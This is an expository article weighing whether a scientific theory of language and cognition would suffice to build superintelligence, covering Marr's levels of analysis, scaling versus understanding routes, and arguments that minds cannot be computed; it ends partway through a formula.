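# Whether superintelligence could be built from a scientific understanding of language and cognition

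## What the question means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all domains. Researchers disagree about how it could be built. One proposal is to use linguistics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science to explain how people use language and think, then build a machine from that explanation and improve it past the human level. Companies built the AI systems of the 2020s differently, by training very large networks on very large amounts of data, and they cannot say in detail how the resulting networks work. The question is therefore both whether a scientific understanding of language and thought would be enough to build a superintelligence and whether it is necessary.

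### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The definition above is close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its most important words are "nearly all", which exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a stricter standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with good enough tools could match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. A system better than every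 individual expert at everything would meet Bostrom's definition but might still fail the DeepMind test.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the lower standard: a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ over which people. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, using versions of tests given to people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Stronger models have since replaced both. GPT-5's results were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The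 test deliberately excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people, so a perfect score would show that a system had reached AGI, but not that it had gone further.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this family of definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. If that is right, a complete theory of the human mind would describe one specialized kind of mind. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, similarly treats human, humanlike and artificial intelligence as regions of a larger space of possible minds, most of it unexplored.

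Suppose a laboratory built a machine that thought exactly as a person does. It would have a human's speed and working memory, because a faithful model of human cognition includes the parts that make people slow and forgetful. Such a machine might still go further because it is software. Genewein and colleagues note that engineers can speed a program up, enlarge its memory, move it to better hardware and copy it with its experience intact, and that the copies can pool what they learn. None of these advantages comes from a theory of cognition, so the theory would only have to get the machine to the human level. It is less clear how far the advantages would take the machine beyond that level. The DeepMind report acknowledges that more copies do not make any one copy cleverer, but says it is hard to deny that billions of fast human-level systems would amount to a superintelligence. That seems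 plausible for problems that can be divided among many workers and doubtful for those that depend on a single insight.

### What counts as understanding a mind

The word "explain" in the proposal is hard to define. The most widely used account of explanation comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that to understand a system that processes information, we have to describe it at three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why a given answer is the right one. The algorithmic level describes the steps and internal representations the system uses to solve it. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a summary from the University of Edinburgh, uses the example of a cash register, for which the three levels are the theory of addition, the procedure of adding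 the last digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors.

In the sentence "The dog that bit the postman ran away," every competent reader knows that the dog ran, even though the words "the postman ran away" stand side by side. A computational account describes what the reader has to work out (who did what to whom) and which facts of English make the dog the one that ran. An algorithmic account describes the procedure the reader uses. Perhaps the reader holds "the dog" in memory until a verb arrives that fits it, or perhaps the reader keeps several interpretations going and discards those that don't fit. Both procedures give the same answer here, but they should lead to different reading times and mistakes, so psychologists try to tell them apart by measuring these. An account of implementation would show which brain cells hold "the dog" in memory, and how.

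Marr thought the top level was the most neglected. He wrote that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers, because aerodynamics is needed to make sense of them. The levels are also partly independent, so a grammar may correctly state what a reader computes without specifying how the brain computes it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses this independence to defend symbolic theories, which describe thought as rules operating on symbols. Neural networks now show much of the behaviour that psychologists once took as evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. This weakens that evidence, but the theories may still be right about the problem the mind solves.

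There need not be exactly three levels. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, has four, with mechanisms separate from hardware.

### Explaining, predicting and building

A scientist can explain a capacity, predict how a system that has it will behave, or build a new system that has it. Success at one of these does not prove that the scientist can do the others.

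Marr's own work includes an explanation that led to a device. He proposed that the retina's first job is to compute ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is a Gaussian blur, ∇² is the Laplacian (an operator that brings out changes in brightness), and the asterisk means applying this filter at every point of the image. Graham Nudd of Hughes Research Laboratories then built a silicon chip that computes the same formula at television rates. The chip is a very small-scale example of the scientific proposal working as intended. Marr conceded that the retina does much else and that a retinal physiologist would not accept the formula as an explanation.

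The step from theory to machine can go wrong because the builders only think they understand the problem. Marr complained that the designers of early networks for stereopsis, the perception of depth from two eyes, never stated the problem precisely, and that almost all their networks computed the wrong thing. The step can also go wrong when the theory is exact but nobody can run it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It revises the weights by the rules of probability as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No other agent does better on average over those environments when they are weighted by simplicity, but AIXI is incomputable. Genewein and colleagues regard it as the best theory of machine intelligence in the limit, and compare it to thermodynamics,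 which is not enough on its own to build a combustion engine. In Marr's terms, AIXI is a finished theory at the top level with no practical algorithm underneath. An understanding sufficient to build a machine would need both the theory and the algorithm, and the algorithm would have to run on affordable hardware.

Researchers can sometimes predict a network's odd errors from its training objective alone, without knowing what algorithm it has learned. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of large language models (LLMs), networks trained first to predict text. The researchers who ran the study reasoned that LLMs would do better when the correct answer was a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When they asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time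 if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

People have already built systems on a large scale without explaining them. Ku and colleagues write that computer scientists "have created systems that they do not understand."

### Three routes

In the understanding route, researchers first explain language and cognition, then build a machine from the explanation. A computational theory with a workable algorithm might be enough, without an account of every neuron. One version is to look for a cognitive architecture, which Rosenbloom defines as the fixed mechanisms of a mind, as opposed to its changing memories. If researchers found the human architecture, they could write it as a program that acquires its memories through experience.

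The scaling route trains general learning systems with ever more computation, data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and postpones explaining how they work. Its progress is often measured in effective compute, which is raw computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. This route relies on more theory than its reputation suggests. Engineers know the training objective exactly, because they wrote it. Genewein and colleagues also point out that brute-force search with more computation fails on nearly everything except toy problems. The breakthroughs came from more efficient search, partly through better inductive biases, which make a learner prefer some hypotheses to others before it sees data. Researchers have to find those biases somewhere, and human cognition is one possible source.

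On the evolutionary route, a computer generates many candidate systems, tests them, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats. Nobody designs the winner in detail. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, makes the case for this shortcut and for learning together. Poggio had worked out the levels with Marr, and thirty years later he put learning and evolution on top of them. Someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognise objects can reproduce that ability, he argued, without understanding which algorithms the machine ends up using. Someone who knows how to evolve a learner need not understand the learning algorithm either. (The same note dismisses deep learning, the method behind today's LLMs, as "likely to be just a distraction," which is worth remembering when experts say which route will pay.)

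Poggio printed two colleagues' objections, which show how the routes overlap. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution is anything more than one particular learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara observed that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so a person can understand learning in Marr's full sense. If a scientist explained how children acquire language and an engineer built a learner on that explanation, the trained machine might be as opaque as any LLM. It would still belong to the understanding route, because an explanation of the human learner came first.

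### How a large language model is trained

Learning to predict the next word is only the first stage of an LLM's training, so scaling can involve more than extending that stage. In this stage, called pretraining, engineers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give the network a passage. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. This process is repeated across large collections of text, and some published collections reach three trillion tokens.

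After pretraining, engineers show the model examples of requests with good responses, so that it learns to answer a question rather than merely continue it. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of software, usually many times. A checking program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model has no human answer to copy at this stage, and training can reward a method that nobody wrote down. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, although board games have rules that settle who won and much of life does not. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages have over the past year begun to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

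The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, but developers can improve its results by letting it write long chains of intermediate reasoning, search among several attempts, or use tools such as a code interpreter. The DeepMind report describes a fairly broad consensus that all this is not yet enough for AGI, and lists continual learning as one of the missing pieces. It counts most of the additions being studied as developments of the present method, and the scaling route includes them too.

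### Sufficient and necessary

Understanding is sufficient for superintelligence if people who had it could build one, and necessary if nobody could build one without it. Either claim can be true while the other is false. If a laboratory reached superintelligence next year by scaling, that would show that no prior explanation of the mind was needed, but not whether such an explanation would have been sufficient. Understanding could also save a great deal of computation even if it were neither sufficient nor necessary. Poggio's note can be cited on both sides of the question of necessity. He says that learning can substitute for understanding, but he concludes that understanding at every level, including evolution, is necessary for building machines that learn to see and think without being programmed to.

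Some evidence bears more on whether a scientific understanding of language and cognition would be sufficient, and some on whether it is necessary. Arguments in principle can bear on both, and a sound proof that no computer could have a mind would rule out all three routes. The history of systems built from theories of language and thought is indirect evidence about sufficiency, since those theories were incomplete and a system may have failed because of what was missing. Studies of people and of trained networks show how much of language and cognition has been explained so far. Experiments that compare learners with and without built-in structure can show whether that structure helps, but only at the scale tested. Measurements of current LLMs bear almost entirely on necessity. So does the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer who understood it, although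 it took far longer than any engineer has. Surveys show what researchers believe and budgets show what funders will pay for, but neither settles whether a route works.

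## The argument that understanding would make superintelligence buildable

The case for the understanding route is a chain of five premises, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. Language and thought are lawful processes, with regularities that someone could in principle write down.
2. Linguistics, psychology, neuroscience and computer science can together find those regularities.
3. The resulting explanation can be precise enough for engineers to turn it into a working program.
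4. The program would be general, so it would cope with new subjects and situations as people do.
5. Engineers, or the machine itself, could extend it far past human limits.

If all five premises are true, understanding is sufficient for superintelligence. The argument leaves open whether understanding is necessary and when superintelligence would be built. Even if each premise is likely, all five together may not be. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance.

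Most of the argument is as old as the field of AI. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to spend two months of the following summer working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ..." This conjecture covers the first three premises. McCarthy and his colleagues also hoped for machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people and improve themselves, which adds the fourth premise and part of the fifth. They thought the main obstacle was that people could not write programs that made full use of the computers they already had.

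Their account of language was the thinnest part. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, so that forming a generalisation means admitting a new word along with rules about what sentences containing it imply. Nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples, as they admitted. (The proposal also lists networks of artificial neurons among its topics, so the scaling route can claim it as an ancestor too.)

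Later authors accept different parts of the argument. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) comes closest to defending all of it. It presents a design for a general AI, which Yudkowsky wrote long before he became known for warning against superintelligence. Two other research programmes stop at the human level. McShane and Nirenburg, in *Linguistics for the Age of AI* (2021), want to build agents that work out the meaning of what people tell them and act on it. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, wants to build machines that first model the world and then learn language. Yudkowsky returned to the first two premises with Nate Soares in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people could in principle understand intelligence but are currently nowhere near doing so.

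### Whether minds follow laws

Thought can be lawful even if people sometimes speak ungrammatically or reason badly, because the laws may be probabilistic and may predict mistakes. But the laws have to be much shorter than a list of everything a person might say or do. Otherwise, a programmer could only copy out the list.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer three pieces of evidence that such laws exist. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke in the same words, which suggests that the same calculation runs each time despite small changes in their surroundings. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain, so there is some structure for her to know. Humans invented nuclear reactors with brains that evolved while people were chipping handaxes, without evolving a special part for the purpose.

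The first two examples are weaker than they look. A repeated joke shows that something stable produces it, but a long table of arbitrary entries would also give the same output for the same entry. The mother makes her predictions with a brain like her child's, so they don't show that anyone could write down what she knows. The handaxe argument is much better. People can do nuclear physics even though their ancestors were never selected for it, so the abilities that evolved for making tools and living in groups must have included something that applies far more widely.

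Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no description of how an LLM works that is both complete and short, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread across a thousand places in the network. The adult human brain might be like that too. They answer this doubt with a comparison to fire, which chemists understand and can produce at will even though nobody can predict which ember will float off a burning log.

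The comparison helps only if the messy detail in a brain matters as little to thinking as the path of an ember matters to burning. Some of that detail, such as a person's vocabulary, knowledge and skills, surely does matter, since a machine with none of these could do very little. The safest version of the first premise is therefore that minds learn according to laws, even if what they learn has no short description.

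### One sentence from sound to action

The second premise refers to several sciences because even a short spoken command involves most of them. McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, gives the example "Grab the fire extinguisher" and says a robot should already be moving by the time the speaker has said it, whatever instructions follow. Suppose a cook shouts this to an assistant when a pan catches fire.

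The assistant hears a continuous stream of sound mixed with the noise of a fan. To explain how the assistant picks out words, researchers need phonetics and phonology, which study speech sounds and how languages organise them, and the neuroscience of hearing. A linguist would then have to explain the grammar, including how the assistant knows who should do the grabbing when the order has no subject. The assistant also has to understand "fire extinguisher" as the name of a device, and "grab" as taking hold of something in a hurry, which differs from its meaning in "grab a sandwich" or "grab attention".

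The word "the" is hard to explain here because it usually signals something the speaker has already mentioned, and nobody had mentioned an extinguisher. McShane's solution relies on scripts, which are stored descriptions of typical events and of the people and things involved in them. In her example, a story about milking cows can mention "the bucket" without introducing it, because everyone knows that milking involves one. The script for a kitchen fire includes an extinguisher in the same way. Explaining how people use "the" therefore requires explaining how they store and retrieve general knowledge, which is a problem for psychologists.

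Psychologists would also have to explain how the assistant knows what the cook wants. The cook wants the fire out, so an assistant who grabbed the extinguisher and just held it would have understood the words but not the purpose of the request. The assistant then has to remember where the extinguisher is, judge whether there is a safe way to reach it, and decide whether to hand it over or use it. Neuroscientists and roboticists would have to explain how an arm lifts a heavy cylinder off a hook, and developmental psychologists how a child learns to do all this. Computer scientists would have to find procedures that do it quickly enough on affordable hardware.

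These stages also interact. If the fan drowns out half of "extinguisher", the sight of the flames helps the assistant hear the word, so a theory of hearing is incomplete without some theory of expectation. Existing projects cover only some of the stages. Reuver (2022), in a review of *Linguistics for the Age of AI*, notes that McShane and Nirenburg's agent starts from text that someone has already transcribed.

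Gaps like that could be more damaging than they seem. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as a system of interdependent parts, like the organs of a body. A person who loses their heart dies rather than becoming less efficient. If he is right, sciences that had explained nine tenths of the mind might not enable anyone to build a mind that works nine tenths as well. He blames the earlier failures of AI on what he calls physics envy, the hope that one simple principle, such as logic or parallel processing, would explain intelligence.

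Yudkowsky partly answers his own objection by arguing that the parts can be crude at first, as long as they are all present. Together they might make a complete but very stupid mind, which its builders could then improve. On this view, researchers need a rough account of every part more urgently than the exact accounts of single parts that academic specialisation tends to produce.

Cognition may be too complicated for people to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such claims have a very poor record. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought biologists were coming to accept a vital principle beyond physics and chemistry, but they later found they didn't need one. They also point to progress on questions that once seemed to belong to philosophy. Information theory defines exactly what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another, and probability theory gives an exact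 rule for how far a piece of evidence should favour one hypothesis over its rival.

This is good evidence that scientists will eventually understand intelligence, but little evidence about when. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine claiming that scientists a million years from now won't understand intelligence much better than scientists did in 2025, which does sound absurd. But the understanding route can compete with the others only if that understanding comes much sooner.

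### From explanation to program

Some scholars claim to have proved mathematically that no computer could reproduce a human mind. A sound proof would refute the third premise, however good the theory was. If no such proof is sound, the best support for the premise is a theory of meaning that somebody has turned into a program.

McShane's system analyses the sentence "A brown squirrel is eating a nut" in steps that can all be explained. A parser, which other researchers wrote, finds the subject, the verb and the object. The program then looks up "eat" in a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses and finds three. Two of them require the words "away at", as when rust eats away at a pipe, so the program discards them. The third points to the concept of ingesting, in a store of about 9,000 concepts with their properties. The entry for ingesting specifies that the one who ingests is normally an animal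 and that the thing ingested is normally food, drink or medicine. "Nut" can mean a food, a crazy person or a machine part, and only the food fits. The program produces a small structure that records an act of eating, the eater and the thing eaten, and the rest of the agent can reason from it.

Harder sentences need more rules. "My grandmother saw her doctor yesterday" could describe an appointment or a chance sighting. The program chooses whichever meaning puts tighter conditions on the words. An appointment requires a professional, whereas anyone can catch sight of any physical object, so the program chooses the appointment. If the sentence continues "at the beach", stored knowledge about where doctors see patients rules the appointment out. But if the grandmother is the leading lawyer in town and the doctor is facing a malpractice suit, a reader sees at once that the doctor was consulting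 her. McShane had no procedure for this case in 2017 and left it for future work on salience, which concerns what stands out as relevant in a given context. Explaining how people find the few relevant facts among the many thousands they know would be a large part of the sciences' task. An engineer could not implement a theory whose only instruction was to use the context.

The usual objection to this kind of work, which researchers call the knowledge bottleneck, is that somebody has to write all the knowledge down. McShane answers that adding knowledge is ordinary labour once the methods exist, and that learning systems also need people to label their training examples. The second point is weaker now, because an LLM gets most of its knowledge from text that nobody labelled for the purpose, and human feedback comes in mainly afterwards. Reuver objected that the 2021 book ignored deep learning,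 which had by then reduced errors on many of the tasks the agent had to perform. In *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, McShane, Nirenburg and English have since argued for hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with knowledge that people supply.

The bottleneck may be easing because LLMs can write code. Tenenbaum expects that within two years, researchers will use their help to program in a day or less the kind of cognitive model that used to take weeks. If he is right, LLMs, which were built by scaling, would supply the labour that efforts to build intelligence from understanding have always lacked.

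McShane and Nirenburg's main claim is that their approach is necessary. Their book presents linguistics as the only way to give machines human-level understanding of language, with statistics and big data in a supporting role. In *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence, AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language* (2021), a news release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), where both of them work, Nirenburg called their approach "absolutely necessary" for AI with human-level abilities. Modelling meaning could be necessary without being sufficient, even for a human-level machine. How well their systems performed is a separate question, since a precise method can still give poor results.

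### Whether the program would be general

McShane considers how a robot assistant should interpret a surgeon who says "Scalpel!" An engineer could write a rule that this word means "Hand me a scalpel," but then every instrument would need its own rule. A more general rule, that the name of any physical object means "Hand me that object," fails on "Nuts!" and "My foot!" McShane prefers a robot that infers what the surgeon needs from the surgeon's plans and its own abilities. A robot that can only hand things over has just one way to respond, but one that can also hold instruments steady, turn them and put them away needs cues to tell which action the surgeon wants. McShane does not think these cues are hard to specify, but says that engineers have to specify them separately for each robot in each setting.

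That system is precise enough to implement but is not general, so the fourth premise does not follow from the third. An explanation might cover every situation researchers had studied without giving a machine any way to deal with a new one.

Tenenbaum contrasts two ways of getting intelligence, "scaling up" and "growing up". When engineers scale up, they start with a simple mechanism that learns patterns in data, make it vastly larger and hope that reasoning, social understanding and everything else emerge. Children and animals, in his account, grow up with brains that can model the world from the start. A mouse has no language, no library of training data and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet it learns to find its way around and handle objects in places it has never seen. Children do the same before they can talk. Language later makes this ability far more powerful,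 because a child can then learn from other people and imagine situations that nobody has seen.

The starting point he proposes is rational world modelling. A world model is an internal model of how things work, which a person or machine uses to predict the results of actions. In a simple form, the value of an action a in a situation s is

V(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′) − C(a),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, P is the probability of each outcome given the situation and the action, R is how rewarding the outcome would be, and C is what the action costs. The machine estimates this value for the courses of action it is considering and chooses the best. The formula is old, and Tenenbaum thinks it roughly describes all animals. People enrich it with models of other people's minds, with moral and social values, and with plans that run for years.

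His group writes world models as probabilistic programs, code that describes how uncertain events arise so that a computer can reason back from what it observes to the likely causes. He faces the same difficulty as McShane. He admits that scientists wrote the code at least in part by hand in every domain where these models predict human judgments well. Since nobody writes code for a child's brain, he asks how people come to have the equivalent, and whether engineers could build a machine that produces it for itself.

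His proposed answer is a model synthesis architecture, a system that builds a small world model for each new problem and then discards it. Suppose someone gives it the results of several canoe races between pairs of athletes and asks how strong Sam is. The system first translates the results and the question into fragments of code. It then uses general knowledge to list, in ordinary English, factors that might matter, such as that athletes differ in strength and that effort varies from race to race. It turns these factors into a probabilistic program, which it runs to get an answer. If someone then adds that one of the athletes had a stomach virus, the system can include illness in the model, though nobody told it in advance that illness was relevant. His group has tested a prototype against human judgments, but he calls the work preliminary.

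This is a serious attempt at generality, but the prototype gets its general knowledge and analogies from an LLM. The probabilistic program makes the reasoning coherent, while the ability to think of stomach viruses and energy drinks comes from a network that developers trained on huge amounts of text and that nobody can fully explain. Tenenbaum replies that an LLM is only one way to do this job, and that in related work a much smaller LLM can do the translating because it does not have to do the reasoning. Both points are fair, but until someone builds a version without a large trained network, the prototype is better evidence for combining the two routes than for understanding alone. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) explicitly recommends such a combination as a path to "more general and more human-like artificial intelligence."

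Tenenbaum does not claim that his approach would lead to superintelligence. He wants machines that are more efficient and think more like people, partly because they would help scientists understand mental illness, child development and education. He doubts that scaling is the best way to reach that goal, but he also calls it "a bet worth pursuing," at least for anyone with a trillion dollars. He asks only that funders also support some work on the alternative, and thinks larger experiments would cost a tiny fraction of what companies now spend on scaling.

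### From the human level to superintelligence

If the first four premises are true, engineers could build a machine with roughly a person's range of abilities and limits, but those premises give no reason to expect it to surpass a person. The fifth premise therefore needs separate evidence, and most of what its supporters offer concerns the advantages a machine would have because it is software.

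Genewein and colleagues point out that these advantages (speed, a larger memory, a change of hardware, copying and shared learning) all grow with computing power. They add a sixth, faster input and output, noting that current LLMs can take in several books in seconds. Identical copies can even share the changes that learning makes to their weights. Sharing is limited, though, because watching a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn to make such decisions oneself.

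Most of these advantages would make a human-like design faster or more numerous without changing how any one copy thinks. That could still take it a long way towards the DeepMind standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in a decade. Two hundred copies of an expert-level machine, each thinking a thousand times as fast as a person, would do as much in one year. This calculation is generous because it assumes that the work divides neatly and that nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish. Even then, the machines would only match the experts, not outperform them as the standard requires. Cost might not be an obstacle for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that trend held, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost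 about a thousand dollars in ten years.

History gives some support to the idea that a large enough quantity of human-level thinking would be sufficient. Yudkowsky points out that human knowledge has grown faster and faster while human brains have stayed essentially the same. People got from stone tools to computer chips by accumulating the results of ordinary thinking over tens of thousands of years. A society of human-like machines that did as much thinking in a few years might advance about as far again.

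Yudkowsky also provides the best counterexample. He writes that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. Even a million fast-thinking chimpanzees would presumably not discover algebra. If some possible minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees, then speeding up and copying a human-like design would not produce such a mind.

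Whether this matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom defines it by performance, so a machine can qualify even if a person could have had every one of its thoughts given enough time. Critics may be right to call such a machine ordinary intelligence with better equipment, but it would still meet his definition. If superintelligence instead means having thoughts that no human could ever have, the argument needs a stronger version of the fifth premise, with evidence that better designs than the human one exist and that engineers could find them.

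A larger working memory might be one such design, since a mind that could consider ten thousand things at once might notice connections that no person would. Yudkowsky suggests that a machine might perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive a room, whereas programmers have to reason through code step by step. He also suggests that it might observe and adjust processes that people cannot inspect in themselves, such as forming a memory.

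But changes like these take the machine beyond what its builders' theory describes. A theory of human thought describes how a mind works within human limits, and some of the mind's best features may exist because of those limits. Tenenbaum's proposed architecture, for example, builds small, temporary models because a mind with limited time and memory cannot reason with one enormous model of everything. Studying people does not show how to organise a mind that could. Genewein and colleagues report a similar argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who thinks that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that could communicate faster might never need to form them. Models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure that this is enough. An engineer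 who removed a human limit would therefore have to find out by experiment what else had changed.

The last argument for the fifth premise is that the machine could do some of that experimenting and improve itself. McCarthy and colleagues thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, but they wrote only three sentences about the idea. Yudkowsky develops it by contrasting such a machine with human culture, in which knowledge accumulates but the brain that produces it stays the same. When a machine rewrites its own design, each improvement can also increase its ability to make the next one. He argues that if people can build a human-level machine, it would be prejudice to insist that the machine could never learn to improve its own program. But he does not consider self-improvement a shortcut to general intelligence, because a weak system makes weak improvements, so human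 programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages.

How far the process would go is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues write that better AI speeds up research, but each further discovery takes more effort than the last. Growth could in principle become faster than exponential, but natural systems run into obstacles and level off in practice, and nobody yet knows at what point research done by AI would do so. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, at least if large groups of AI systems working together are counted.

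All of this would also apply to a human-level machine produced by scaling or evolutionary search, because that machine would be software. A machine built from understanding might have one advantage, because its builders would know what each part was for and could give it that knowledge to use in redesigning itself. A trained network would first have to figure out how it worked, or else improve its successors the way its makers had improved it, by training them and seeing what happened.

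## Arguments that minds cannot be modelled or learned by computers

Two works try to prove that a machine with human intelligence cannot be built, but they start from different views of the mind. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that no one could describe a mind mathematically in a form that a computer can run. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but argue that no one could find the right program by having a computer learn it from examples.

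### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible, however much money and computing power people use. They reason that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. In the University at Buffalo news release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" greater than the invention of calculus.

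A complex system, as the term is used here, has parts that change one another as they interact. Energy constantly flows through it, so it never settles, and what happens next depends on its surroundings and its history. A jet engine is complicated but not complex. Its thousands of parts keep their properties while it runs, so engineers can calculate what the whole engine will do. Brains are complex systems. Hearing a sentence slightly alters the connections between brain cells, so a person who hears it again has a slightly different brain. The equations for such systems often have no exact solution, and small errors in measuring the starting state can grow until a prediction is useless. Statistical models may not help either, because they assume that new cases will resemble old ones.

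Conversation is especially hard to model because it joins two of these systems. "It's getting late" can be a hint to leave when a host says it at midnight, or a warning when a colleague says it before a deadline. The reply then changes what the first speaker wants to say next. The number of possible conversations is unlimited, and each depends on the speakers' aims and shared past, so even an enormous collection of old conversations might be a poor guide to the next one. On this view, a machine could manage a narrow exchange, such as booking a table, but not open-ended talk.

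If the argument is sound, it counts against all three routes, since each ends in a program that runs on a computer. It counts most directly against the understanding route, whose researchers intend to model the mind. Engineers who scale up networks are not trying to model a brain. To rule out their route or the evolutionary one, Landgrebe and Smith also need the premise that a machine can match human intelligence only if it contains a mathematical model of the system that produces intelligence in people.

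### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

One good reason to doubt that further premise is that an inexact model may be enough. Meteorologists cannot forecast whether it will rain in a particular town two months from now, but their simulations still produce realistic storms and seasons. Similarly, a machine taking part in a conversation has to say something sensible, and there are usually many sensible things to say. It doesn't have to predict what a particular person would say, just as people can hold conversations without being able to predict each other.

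The second is that engineers may be able to reproduce the behaviour without imitating the brain. A calculator adds without simulating neurons. A defender of the argument could answer that the calculator works only because addition has an exact definition, and nobody has one for conversing well. That is a fair objection to a program written by hand, as McShane's difficulty in stating how context determines what a sentence means shows. It is much weaker against a trained network, because its engineers supply examples and scores instead of a definition.

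The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book appeared a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026, LLMs could hold long conversations on almost any subject, take hints, and refer back to what someone said an hour earlier. Nobody wrote equations for a brain, or for conversation, to build them. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) nevertheless kept their core argument in the second edition. This is consistent, because they claim that no machine will equal human intelligence as a whole, and a fluent machine might still fall well short of that. But the fluency of LLMs makes it harder to believe their further premise that equalling human intelligence requires a model of a complex system. If machines can converse this well without such a model, it is unclear which ability would require one. The argument would be easier to test if it named a task that no computer could ever do.

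### What it means for a problem to be intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues concede that if human cognition is computation, then a program that behaves like a person exists. But they ask whether anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and c is a fixed number. Other problems are intractable. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps. For an input of size 100, it would take about 10³⁰ steps, while fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. For an input of size 500, it would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. An algorithm that needed n² steps would take 10,000 steps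 for the first input and 250,000 for the second. Faster computers barely help with the exponential algorithm, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle an input only about ten units larger in the same time.

To apply this idea to AI, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The records come from a probability distribution D. Dr Ingenia has ideal working conditions, with records that contain no errors and the freedom to use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

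Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

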